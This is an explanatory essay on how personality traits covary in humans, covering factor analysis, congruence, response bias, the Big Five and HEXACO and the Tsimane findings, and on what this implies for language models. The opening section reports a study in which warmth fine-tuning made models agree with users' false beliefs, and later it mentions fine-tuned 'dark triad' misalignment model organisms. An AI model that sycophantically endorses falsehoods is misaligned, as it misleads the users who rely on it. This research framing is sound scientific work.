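# Human personality structure as a model for how traits move together in language models

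## What it means for traits to go together, in people and in models

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as worrying, keeping appointments, or giving way in an argument. In people, certain traits tend to occur together. Someone who talks easily to strangers usually enjoys crowds too. Psychologists have spent about a century studying these patterns, and researchers now ask whether the same ones appear in large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. For a model, a trait means a tendency that recurs across many prompts, and using the word does not imply that the model has inner experience.

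The answer matters to developers because when they adjust some traits on purpose, others change too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on ordinary chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be friendlier, under instructions to preserve the facts. The resulting models agreed with users' false beliefs more often than the originals did, which nobody had intended. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the model sympathizes and agrees. Warmth and deference may form a bundle in models, as they may in people, who often soften the truth to keep a friend. Or the training text may have happened to carry both. To distinguish these explanations, we need to be clear about what "going together" means, starting with how psychologists find bundles of traits.

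### How answers become factors

Psychologists measure traits mostly by questionnaire. Each item is a short statement, such as "I worry about things", and respondents rate how well it describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreeing with this item raises a person's score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, so psychologists call it forward-keyed. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it lowers the score.

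Once many people have answered the items, we can calculate a correlation for each pair, a number from −1 (whoever scores high on one scores low on the other) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. The grid of these numbers is called the correlation matrix. Here is an invented one for four items, with factor analysis results in the last two columns.

| Item | A | B | C | D | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
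| A. I talk to strangers at parties | 1 | −.56 | .08 | −.06 | .8 | .1 |
| B. I stay in the background | −.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −.7 | 0 |
| C. I finish what I start | .08 | 0 | 1 | −.48 | 0 | .8 |
| D. I leave a mess behind me | −.06 | 0 | −.48 | 1 | 0 | −.6 |

Factor analysis searches for a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that could have produced the grid. A loading is the strength of the relation between an item and a factor; when the factors do not correlate with each other, it equals the correlation between the item and the factor. Here, loadings on two factors reproduce all six correlations in the grid. Multiplying two items' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation between the items. For A and B that is (.8 × −.7) + (.1 × 0) = −.56, and for A and C it is (.8 × 0) + (.1 × .8) = .08. The analyst then names each factor based on the items that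 load on it, here perhaps sociability and orderliness.

The four items in this example are too few to determine the loadings, because many pairs of numbers multiply to −.56. Real inventories use dozens or hundreds of items for that reason. But even with more items, the correlations don't determine how the factors should be rotated. If we rotate both factors by 45 degrees, item A loads .64 and .49, item C loads .57 and −.57, and the other items' loadings change in the same way. The new loadings reproduce exactly the same correlations. The first factor would now run from shy, messy people to sociable, orderly ones, and nothing in the data rules that out. Analysts usually follow a sensible convention and choose the rotation in which each item loads strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the rest.

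Two sets of factors dominate the study of personality. The Big Five are openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, diligence), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (kindness, trust) and neuroticism (worry, unstable moods). The six HEXACO factors are honesty-humility (sincerity, fairness, little greed), emotionality (fear, sentiment, need for support), extraversion, agreeableness (patience, slowness to anger), conscientiousness and openness. A quick temper counts toward neuroticism in the Big Five and against agreeableness in HEXACO, partly because the two schemes place their axes differently.

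### Response bias, and whether two groups share a factor

Not every regularity in a set of answers comes from a trait. Response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says; acquiescence is the case of agreeing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a single answer as a sum:

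x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the respondent's bias and ε is noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers 4 to a forward-keyed item and 2 to a reverse-keyed one. Someone with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give these two people the same score.

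Bias can also distort a factor analysis by hiding the relation between opposite items and making unrelated items look similar. In the four-item example, adding a bias to every answer, with half the variance of the answers and no relation to either trait, shrinks the correlation between A and B from −.56 to −.04 and raises the correlation between A and C from near zero to .39.

The usual defence is to reverse-key half the items. *Measuring single constructs by single items* points out that this will not remove all the acquiescence, since people may acquiesce differently to a statement with a "not" in it. But researchers can see the bias by averaging each respondent's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers separately. Trait differences push the two averages in opposite directions and bias pushes them in the same direction, so their covariance across respondents equals the variance of the bias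 minus the variance of the trait. On neuroticism items, Meyer and colleagues found that the two averages correlated at −.82 across 20,993 people, as one would hope, but at +.68 across 56 language models. Five of those models gave the same number for every item in the inventory.

Even without bias, a questionnaire may track a trait differently in two groups. Comparing their scores makes sense only under measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire across socioeconomic status*, a study of children's mental health scores, describes the customary levels, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance requires the same number of factors with the same pattern of items on each. Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be the same size. Scalar invariance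 further requires that respondents with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average, regardless of group. Models trained to deny having feelings would answer "I worry about things" with a 1, however hesitant and apologetic their behaviour elsewhere. Scalar invariance between people and those models would fail, so the models' lower neuroticism scores would not be evidence that they were less neurotic.

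Researchers often ask something weaker, namely whether two groups yield recognisably the same factor. For this they use Tucker's congruence coefficient. With x and y as the two lists of loadings for the same items,

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Take factor 1 from the table, with loadings of .8, −.7, 0 and 0, and suppose a second group produced .6, −.5, .3 and 0. The numerator is .83, the denominator .89, and φ comes to .93. A common reading takes .85 to .94 as fair similarity and .95 upward as the same factor. So .93 is a respectable score, even though in the second group finishing what one starts has crept into sociability. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, find general agreement only that a value below .80 means different factors, with a large grey area above it.

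The coefficient also tends to be high when most loadings share a sign. Lovik and colleagues describe a list of positive loadings for which no reshuffling could bring φ below .67, so a broad factor on which everything loads the same way can score well even if the sizes of the loadings match poorly. Their modification replaces each product in the numerator with its absolute value, so forgetting to flip reverse-keyed items doesn't lower the result. But the original coefficient is better for studying which traits rise together and which move in opposition, because it takes the signs into account.

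### Three ways for traits to go together

Trait covariation is the pattern of which traits rise and fall together across a set of cases. So far, the cases have been many people who each answer once. They could also be many moments in one person's life. Alternatively, an experimenter could change one trait and see whether the others change. The psychologist Raymond Cattell pictured observational data as a box with people along one edge, variables along another and occasions along the third. The pattern across people can differ from the pattern across occasions for one person.

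Two variables can be related one way across people and the opposite way within each person. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) uses typing as its standard example. With invented numbers, a beginner types 40 words a minute with 8 errors a page, an office worker 60 with 5, and a professional typist 80 with 2. Across these three, speed and errors have a perfect negative correlation. But if each of them types ten words a minute faster, their errors rise to 10, 7 and 4. The correlation across typists comes from skill, which makes people both fast and accurate, and hurrying doesn't improve skill. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a lack of correlation across typists that hurrying has no effect. If differences in skill and differences in haste happened to cancel out, speed and errors would be uncorrelated across typists,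 but hurrying would still cause errors.

The same thing could happen with models. Suppose the best-funded developers make models that are both warmer and more accurate than everyone else's. Warmth and accuracy would then correlate positively across the models on the market, but training any one of them to be warmer could still make it less accurate.

Real personality data contain such reversals. Heyde, Wille and colleagues (2023), in *Translating trait to state assessment*, asked 114 working adults to rate their momentary state twice a day for two weeks, which gave 1,306 reports. Two of the states were sides of narcissism: admiration (feeling brilliant, superior) and rivalry (feeling contemptuous, resentful). People who averaged high on one tended to average high on the other, with a correlation of .49. Within a person, from one moment to the next, the correlation was −.05. The correlation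 between rivalry and conscientiousness changed sign, from −.62 between people to +.24 within them. Heyde and colleagues suspect that the workplace setting contributed to the positive correlation, and they measured each Big Five state with only a couple of adjective items, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Differences between the two levels are not unusual, however. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a review of the problem, describes an analysis of six samples in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people, while a small share of individuals avoided things less when they felt more fear.

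The two slices have to agree only if the system is ergodic, a condition Borsboom and Haslbeck take from the psychologist Peter Molenaar. It requires that each person's behaviour shows no trend over time and that the same process governs everyone. Gas particles come close to being interchangeable in this way, but people do not. Borsboom and Haslbeck still think correlations across people are useful evidence about what happens inside them, and they point out that the case that smoking causes cancer rested largely on differences between people. Such evidence narrows down the theories that could be true, but we can't predict from it alone what an intervention will do.

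Watching one person over time also can't replace an experiment, because a bad morning can raise rivalry and lower self-esteem without either affecting the other. Experiments can be ambiguous too, because an intervention usually causes some off-target change, which is change in traits other than the one it was meant to change. If training a model to be warmer also makes it more deferential, the increased warmth may have made it more deferential, or the model may have learned both traits from the training replies. The off-target change looks the same in either case, but only the first would give a developer reason to expect it from every method of making a model warmer.

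### What stands in for a person

Measuring a correlation requires a set of cases that differ. In studies of people, the cases are individual people, but researchers studying language models have used at least four kinds of case, and a result about one kind may not hold for another.

Released models are the nearest thing to a population of people, because researchers can give them all the same questionnaire and treat each model as a respondent. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires and found one dominant dimension of difference between them. But released models may differ too little on the traits in question. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Much of the difference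 between models may also be bias. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between their models to bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Released models also come in families from a few developers, so they are not independent in the way unrelated people are. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), five factors replicated between halves of the data with congruence of at least .957, but when OpenAI's four models were left out, congruence for one of the five, verbosity, fell to .611.

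A researcher who wants more spread can create it by fine-tuning. A language model is a large collection of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions match its training text. Fine-tuning continues that process on a finished model with a much smaller set of examples. Ibrahim and colleagues needed only 1,617 conversations, and two passes through them produced most of the gain in warmth. The changes to the weights persist, so each fine-tuned copy can count as a separate individual. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) made eight variants of each of seven models, for a total of 56. Some variants learned from questionnaire items for one trait of the dark triad, which consists of three callous and self-serving traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Others learned from the opposite of one trait, and two variants of each model learned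 from all three traits or all three opposites. Comparing a variant with its own starting model is a true experiment. Pooling all 56 as if they were a population is riskier, because the variants that learned all three traits or all three opposites would make the traits correlate by design.

Using personas takes even less work, because the weights stay the same and only the prompt changes, for example from a retired teacher to a nervous student. The resulting variation in answers can look very human. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave personas to 11 models and measured how consistently they answered the items for each Big Five trait, using Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as the items agree. The averages ran from .79 to .86, about what human samples show. Yet the self-reports hardly predicted what the models did, with correlations of about .06 to .07, so a model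 can evidently describe itself consistently without acting on that description.

The fourth kind involves a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text, instead of respondents. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. To find a direction for agreeableness, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, ran 500 first-person statements by an agreeable character and 500 by a disagreeable one through a model, averaged the activations for each set, and took half the difference between the averages. Steering means adding such a direction v to the activations h while the model writes, in an amount α that the researcher chooses, so that h becomes h + αv. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the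 effect ends when the researcher stops adding the direction.

Unlike that method, a sparse autoencoder doesn't start from a trait somebody has already named. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up entries from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty that keeps all but a few entries at zero for any given piece of text. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active and guess at a label, such as "flattery" or "legal language", though some features don't fit any label. They can then steer the model with a feature as with any other direction.

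Two trait directions in a model can be compared by the angle between them, rather than by a correlation across a population. The cosine of that angle is close to 1 if the directions point nearly the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built trait directions one at a time inside a single model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that their arrangement matched the one in millions of human ratings, with a social and an intellectual axis as the main dimensions. This result is about how the model represents traits, not how it behaves, but the angles give a prediction that steering can test. If the directions for warmth and deference had a cosine of .6, each unit of steering along the warmth direction would also move the activations .6 of a unit along the deference direction, and the model should become more deferential unless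 its later layers undo the shift.

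## How the Big Five and HEXACO were found, and the populations in which they fail to appear

The Big Five questionnaires that researchers now give to language models descend from lists of words in dictionaries. Those lists are based on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people coin words for differences that matter to them, so an important difference between people should have many words describing it. Saucier and Goldberg, two psychologists who worked on such lists, compare trait words to everyday ideas like height, weight and age, which a science of physical differences can hardly do without, although it needs other concepts too.

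In a lexical study, researchers copy out of a dictionary every word that can describe a person, then cut the list to a few hundred words, usually keeping the common ones. They ask several hundred people to rate how well each word describes themselves or somebody they know, and factor-analyse the ratings. The researchers have the most choice when they cut the list, and whatever they leave out can't form a factor later. A narrow selection keeps only words for stable dispositions, such as "patient", while a broad one also includes judgements of a person ("wicked"), passing states ("weary") and social standing ("famous").

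In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 English terms for describing people. Raymond Cattell reduced them to a few dozen clusters, and in 1961 two US Air Force researchers, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, found that ratings on these clusters repeatedly produced five factors. Lewis Goldberg later found much the same five in far larger sets of adjectives. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa added agreeableness and conscientiousness to their existing questionnaire, which measured neuroticism, extraversion and openness.

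Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992) pointed out that trait words don't fit perfectly into the usual rotation of the five factors, in which each word belongs to one factor. Where many words lie between two factors, the axes can shift in a language with a slightly different set of trait words.

### From five factors to six

Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) recount that in Hungarian and Italian, agreeableness split into two factors and the five-factor solutions had no factor for intellect. Agreeableness also split in Korean and French. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, therefore compared six-factor solutions across languages. They found a similar set of six factors in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, and this set became HEXACO. According to *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical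 Studies*, many of the studies that had confirmed the Big Five also yield these six if the analyst extracts one more factor from the same data.

The sixth factor, honesty-humility, groups words such as "sincere" and "greedy" that have no separate factor in a five-factor solution. There, some of their variance goes to agreeableness, because honest people are often pleasant to deal with, and some to conscientiousness, because it is hard to be both dutiful and dishonest. A Big Five scale that mixes gentleness with honesty could therefore rate both a patient, soft-spoken swindler and a bad-tempered, honest treasurer as moderately agreeable. HEXACO gives the swindler high agreeableness and low honesty-humility, and the treasurer the reverse. This distinction is directly relevant to the dark traits.

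### The case for universality

Most of the evidence that the Big Five are universal comes from translated questionnaires. For *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective*, McCrae, Terracciano and colleagues (2005) collected ratings of 11,985 people by having college students in 50 cultures rate a man or woman they knew well. Separate factor analyses clearly reproduced the American structure in most cultures, and McCrae and colleagues could recognise it in all of them. Only India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria had an average congruence below .90 with the American loadings. But some individual factors matched poorly. Openness had a congruence of only .53 in Botswana and .56 in Nigeria, far below the .80 minimum for similarity.

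College students did the rating everywhere, so the raters probably differed less than their cultures did. The method of comparison also favors the theory, because researchers in this tradition usually apply a Procrustes rotation, which turns the new sample's factors until their loadings are as close as possible to the American ones. Analysts have to choose some rotation, but Saucier, Georgiades and colleagues (2005), who studied Greek trait words, object that this test is so lenient that several different structures might pass it. A translated questionnaire also keeps the concepts chosen for the original, whereas a lexical study starts again from the local dictionary.

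### The Tsimane

The Big Five structure fails even the lenient test among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia. The Tsimane grow plantains, rice and manioc, fish, and hunt, and they live in villages of 30 to 500 people. About a quarter of adults can read. For *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) gave a Big Five inventory to 632 adults from 28 villages, who averaged 1.2 years of schooling.

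Two bilingual Tsimane assistants and Gurven translated the inventory from Spanish. Another translator translated it back into Spanish as a check, and the group then discussed the items until they had versions that worked. Tsimane has no word for "art", so they expressed "few artistic interests" as not liking to play music, sing, tell stories or draw. They dropped one of the 44 items, "has an active imagination", because they could not find a phrase that people understood consistently. A Tsimane assistant read the rest aloud to respondents in private. Respondents answered on a five-point scale illustrated with drawings, from a pair of legs for 1 to a whole person for 5.

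The items did not group into the expected Big Five factors. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .31 for neuroticism to .69 for conscientiousness. After Procrustes rotation toward a sample of American students, congruence averaged .62, and no factor exceeded .68. The Big Five scores also correlated with one another far more strongly than usual. Extraversion correlated at .60 with both conscientiousness and openness.

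Gurven and colleagues propose two factors in place of the five. The first, prosociality, combines items from extraversion and agreeableness, such as being talkative, outgoing, trusting and forgiving, with being original. The second, industriousness, includes being thorough, energetic, persevering, inventive and a reliable worker. "Reserved" and "talkative" loaded in the same direction on prosociality. The Tsimane admire people who speak confidently and modestly in public, and Gurven and colleagues suspect that respondents took "reserved" to mean not boastful.

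Gurven and colleagues also had 430 adults rate their spouses, to test whether the Big Five had failed to appear because people were describing themselves. The Big Five fit these ratings even less well, with an average congruence of .56. Two factors again stood out, and they matched the two from the self-reports at .91 and .89. This agreement is the best argument for a "Tsimane Big Two", but the evidence for two factors is weaker than the evidence against the Big Five among the Tsimane. In the self-reports, the first factor explained 20.8% of the variance before rotation and the second only 5.2%, which looks more like one factor than two. Gurven and colleagues stress that the two factors were uncorrelated, but the rotation they used forces factors to be uncorrelated. *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* later found a single general factor in the same people.

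Shyness during the interview may also have made the traits harder to tell apart. People who seemed shy to the assistant scored lower on extraversion (a correlation of −.58), as expected, but also on openness (−.51), agreeableness (−.50) and conscientiousness (−.43). Shy Tsimane may really be less conscientious, or people who are shy in front of an interviewer may give modest answers about everything.

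### Interviews and internet questionnaires

A much larger study suggests that interviews are part of the reason the Big Five fail to appear in some populations. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, compiled 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Most of their analysis uses 15 items, three per trait, from the World Bank's STEP programme, which interviewed people in 14 countries, mainly in cities. They compared these surveys with answers from 198,356 people in the same 14 countries who had filled in the inventory on a website that tells visitors about their personality. They corrected all the data for acquiescence.

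| Data | Average correlation, items for the same trait | Average correlation, items for different traits | Congruence with US loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP interviews | .26 | .09 | .73 |
| STEP interviews, college-educated only | .26 | .09 | .73 |
| Other surveys with the 15 items | .17 | .08 | .71 |
| Internet, same countries as STEP | .32 | .09 | .90 |
| US comparison sample | .45 | .10 | – |

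Every item loaded most strongly on its intended factor in only two of the 23 survey datasets with these items, but in ten of the 14 internet datasets. Congruence in Colombia was .72 in the interviews and .97 on the internet, and in Vietnam it was .69 and .98. This gap matters because economists use these scales to predict earnings. Conscientiousness, a standard predictor in the United States, did not significantly predict income in 10 of the 14 countries. A reader who trusted the scale might conclude that being organised doesn't raise income there, when the scale may not have measured how organised people are.

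Laajaj and colleagues infer that culture is unlikely to be the main cause, since the internet and face-to-face samples came from the same countries. This argument is only partly persuasive, because the internet respondents were young, 81% had been to college, and they answered in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. A Vietnamese student who takes personality tests in English for fun may have more in common with American students than with a Vietnamese neighbour. Age does not explain the difference between the samples, because congruence remained at .89 when the internet sample was limited to people aged 26 to 48. But statistical adjustment cannot correct for the fact that the internet respondents sought out a personality test while the others were interviewed at home.

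### Two factors in nine languages

Lexical studies avoid the problem of imported questions. In *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages*, Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues (2014) looked for a structure that appears in very different vocabularies. They took existing data for Chinese, Korean, Filipino, Turkish, Greek, Polish and Hungarian, and added two African languages, Maa (spoken by the Maasai) and Supyire Senoufo. Few speakers of either African language can read it, so an interviewer read out about 200 common terms for describing people. Each participant described someone they admired, and most then described someone they admired less.

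Saucier and colleagues extracted two factors for each language, listed the 50 words that best marked each factor, and checked which English translations recurred. Twenty English words appeared in at least five of the nine languages, and 17 of those always fell on the same factor. If words landed on the two factors at random, five languages would agree on a word one time in 16, so we would expect about one of the 20 to be consistent. They call the factors social self-regulation (patient, polite, disciplined) and dynamism (energetic, daring, sociable). The Maasai version of dynamism also included wealth and good health, with illness and bewitchment at the other end, because the word list was broad.

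The agreement broke down in solutions with three to seven factors. The two African languages resembled neither each other nor the languages already studied. *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014) finds a slightly larger common core across 11 lexical studies, with three components: dynamism, affiliation and order. Broad factors replicate more easily because they require less detailed agreement between studies, so the number of factors that count as universal depends partly on how much disagreement researchers accept.

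The two Tsimane factors differ from social self-regulation and dynamism, the two found across nine languages. Industriousness is its own factor among the Tsimane, while in several of the nine languages "industrious" goes with politeness and patience under social self-regulation. "Talkative" goes with trust and forgiveness among the Tsimane, but falls under dynamism in those languages. The Tsimane factors also differ from the metatraits, stability and plasticity, which group the Big Five without splitting any of them. So the evidence does not support a rule that small societies have two factors and large ones five.

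### Poor measurement or a different structure

Acquiescence explains less of the Tsimane result than one might expect. The Tsimane agreed too readily by an average of .23 of a scale point, about as much as Germans with little schooling (.25). Their congruence was .60 after correcting for this, about the same as before. Dropping the 16 reverse-keyed items raised it to .76, so negative or awkward wording had lowered it somewhat. But .76 is still low, and part of the rise may only reflect that more of the remaining loadings share a sign.

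The evidence on schooling is mixed. Tsimane who had been to school fitted the Big Five slightly worse than those who had not (.58 against .63), but this is a weak test because the sample had so little schooling. The second row of the table gives a better test, in which college education made no difference. Laajaj and colleagues cite German research in which the five factors were clear among highly educated people but blurred among less educated people. Laajaj and colleagues also found higher congruence in regions where people read better, but the relation was no longer significant when they compared regions within the same country.

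Bad translation can ruin individual items, but it can't explain the gap in Colombia, where people answered in Spanish both in the interviews and online. *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa*, a study in Burkina Faso, compared a French version of a Big Five inventory with one in Mooré, a local language. The two versions matched the expected factors about equally well, at .83 on average, though the analysts found three or four factors in Mooré when they estimated the number from the data.

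Interviewers affect how people answer personality questions. In the STEP surveys, the interviewer accounted for 5.3% of the variation in answers on average, and for up to 25% in some regions. Interviewers might have worked in different neighbourhoods, so Laajaj and colleagues also assigned them at random in two other surveys, where they still explained 9% of the variation in Kenya and 3% in Colombia. But removing the interviewer did not make the Big Five appear. In an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers, those who filled in the form themselves gave somewhat cleaner data than those who answered aloud, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and neither group's data was as clean as the internet data.

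None of these faults seems large enough to explain the result alone, though they may well add up. In Bolivia's STEP survey, also done by interview, congruence was .84 and all 15 items loaded on the expected factors. The Tsimane inventory had more items and a different American benchmark, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the Big Five can evidently be recovered by interview in Bolivia, so its absence among the Tsimane comes from something about them or about putting these questions to them.

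The Greek, Hungarian and Chinese lexical studies are harder to dismiss as evidence against five universal factors. Participants filled in written forms in their own languages, so poor interviewing does not explain the results. Saucier and colleagues count all three studies as failing to give good support to the Big Five. When researchers choose trait words from the local language, the five factors do not appear reliably even among literate people.

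### How social roles could change the number of factors

Some of the difference may be real. To explain it, Gurven and colleagues suggest that traits go together when people need all of them to succeed. A Tsimane man gains allies by being outgoing, trustworthy and generous at the same time, and village life offers few other ways to get ahead. In a city, people can succeed with different combinations of traits, for example as a quiet accountant or a blunt surgeon.

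Smaldino, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2019), in *Niche diversity can explain cross-cultural differences in personality structure*, turned this idea into a simulation. Each simulated person begins with a set of traits, all random numbers between 0 and 1. The society has M niches, meaning social or economic roles, and each niche has its own random ideal value for every trait and room for an equal share of the population. People join the niche closest to their traits that still has a place. Each trait then moves toward the ideal:

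t ← t + p(τ − t)

Here t is the person's trait, τ is the niche's ideal value for that trait, and p is plasticity, from 0 (people never change) to 1 (they fit the niche exactly).

The effect of the number of niches, M, is easiest to see when p = 1, because everyone in a niche then becomes identical and the population occupies only M points. Suppose there are two niches, farmers with patience .8 and boldness .3, and traders with patience .4 and boldness .9. Patience and boldness then correlate at −1, and every other pair of traits correlates at +1 or −1. With M equally full niches, the expected squared correlation between two traits is 1/(M − 1), which is .25 for five niches and about .01 for a hundred. M points can span at most M − 1 dimensions, so two niches allow only one factor and three allow at most two. When p is lower, people keep some of their initial randomness and the correlations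 are weaker, but they still fall as the number of niches grows. In the simulations with 50 traits, more niches also produced more factors.

The model explains how strongly traits might correlate, but not which ones. Its ideals are random, so nothing in it makes talkativeness correlate with sociability rather than with neatness. It could produce a society with two factors, but it could not predict that they would be prosociality and industriousness.

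Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations*, tested the idea using online Big Five questionnaires from 685,089 people. They estimated each nation's niche diversity from the variety of its exports, the share of people in cities and the Human Development Index. In a nation one standard deviation higher in niche diversity, covariation among the Big Five traits was .52 standard deviations lower and the effective number of dimensions was .53 standard deviations higher. Both results held after controlling for acquiescence, English proficiency, homicide and several other variables.

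In raw terms the second effect is .13 of a dimension, on an average of 4.47, which is too small to explain a drop from five factors to two. Durkee and colleagues also calculated the number of dimensions from the five trait scores, so it could never exceed five or reveal a regrouping of items like the Tsimane one. Everybody answered in English, which leaves out most villagers. The Human Development Index includes education, so nations with more niches by this measure also tend to have more schooling, and the study can't fully separate the two. The model also predicts that people will vary more on each trait where there are more niches. Smaldino and colleagues had found this in 55 nations, but Durkee and colleagues found no reliable relation in 115. The hypothesis has some support as an explanation of modest differences between countries, but it remains a plausible guess about the large difference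 between the Tsimane and American students.

### The defenders' reply, and what a missing factor would mean

Defenders of the Big Five have mostly answered that bad measurement hides a real structure, and Laajaj and colleagues also allow that the five factors may be universal but hard to detect in surveys. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023) make a more careful claim in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*. They call the five factors near-universal, meaning that they hold in most cultures but perhaps not in all, and they separate universality across cultures from universality across persons. A few exceptions don't refute near-universality, but supporting it requires a fair sample of cultures, and much of the evidence so far comes from students and internet users. Recent work has not closed that gap. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026),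 in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications on measures that might work across cultures, but concentrated on research in English.

To the objection that the Tsimane result reflects bad measurement, Gurven and colleagues reply that even if a better method revealed the Big Five there, researchers would still have to explain why verbal reports fail to reveal it among the Tsimane but do so almost everywhere in the developed world.

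Whether the five factors appear depends on the population and the method. If a factor analysis of language models failed to produce them, that alone would not set the models apart from people, because the same analysis fails for Tsimane farmers and for most of the household surveys in Laajaj and colleagues' collection. To show that models have a structure unlike that of humans, a researcher first has to rule out the ordinary causes of failure, including response bias, and then compare the models with more than one human population. American students, the usual benchmark, are an unusually favourable case for the Big Five.

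## Why traits covary: a common cause or a network of influences

Factor analysis shows which traits go together in a population, but not why. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that something unobserved, such as a property of the nervous system, causes all the traits in a group. The other is that the traits cause one another. Both explanations can fit the same correlations perfectly, but they predict different results when somebody changes one of the traits, as a developer tries to do when making a chatbot warmer.

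### The common-cause model

Take three traits that might belong to agreeableness: warmth, trust and deference. In a common-cause model, a person's level on each trait is a sum:

x = λη + ε

Here η is the person's level on the unobserved factor, λ is the trait's loading and ε is everything else that affects this trait. Suppose the loadings are .8 for warmth, .7 for trust and .6 for deference, and all variables have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two traits is then the product of their loadings, which gives .56 for warmth and trust, .48 for warmth and deference, and .42 for trust and deference. The traits are connected only through η, so warmth and trust would be uncorrelated among people with the same η.

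Many personality psychologists take this causal reading literally. In *Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) cite McCrae and Costa, who assume that extraversion makes people go to parties and therefore answer yes to a questionnaire item about going to parties. It is much less clear what η might be in the body. Wilt et al. (2012) agree that nobody should mistake a questionnaire factor for a real thing, but they point to theories that trace the major dimensions of personality to neurophysiology.

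### The network model

Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) reject the common-cause explanation in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*. In their view, liking company leads people to go to parties, and a few good parties may make them like company more. Extraversion is then a name for a cluster of feelings, thoughts and habits that sustain one another.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, had already worked out a model of this kind for mental abilities. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and the usual explanation is a general factor, g. In the alternative, called mutualism, abilities help one another to grow during development. A large vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. When growth stops, each ability satisfies

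xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level the person would reach without help from the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Suppose there are two abilities, M is .3 in both directions, and the two K's are unrelated and vary equally. Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + .3K₂)/.91 and x₂ = (K₂ + .3K₁)/.91. Each ability now contains some of the other's K, so the two correlate at .55 without any common cause.

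If g grows out of such exchanges, it should get stronger as children develop. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this prediction in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only weakly up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase came from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. This result fails to confirm mutualism but does not refute it, so the model remains more elegant than well supported.

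### One set of correlations, two models

To draw warmth, trust and deference as a network, researchers usually calculate partial correlations. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two traits when the other measured traits are held constant. With three traits the formula is

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

For warmth and trust, that is (.56 − .48 × .42) / √((1 − .48²)(1 − .42²)) = .45.

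| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and trust | .56 | .45 |
| Warmth and deference | .48 | .33 |
| Trust and deference | .42 | .21 |

In the network, each trait is a point (a node), and each line between two points (an edge) is weighted by their partial correlation. A network theorist reads the edges as direct influences. But we calculated them from a matrix that a single factor had generated, and we could recover the original correlations from them. We therefore couldn't determine from any amount of this kind of data whether a common factor or direct influences produced the correlations.

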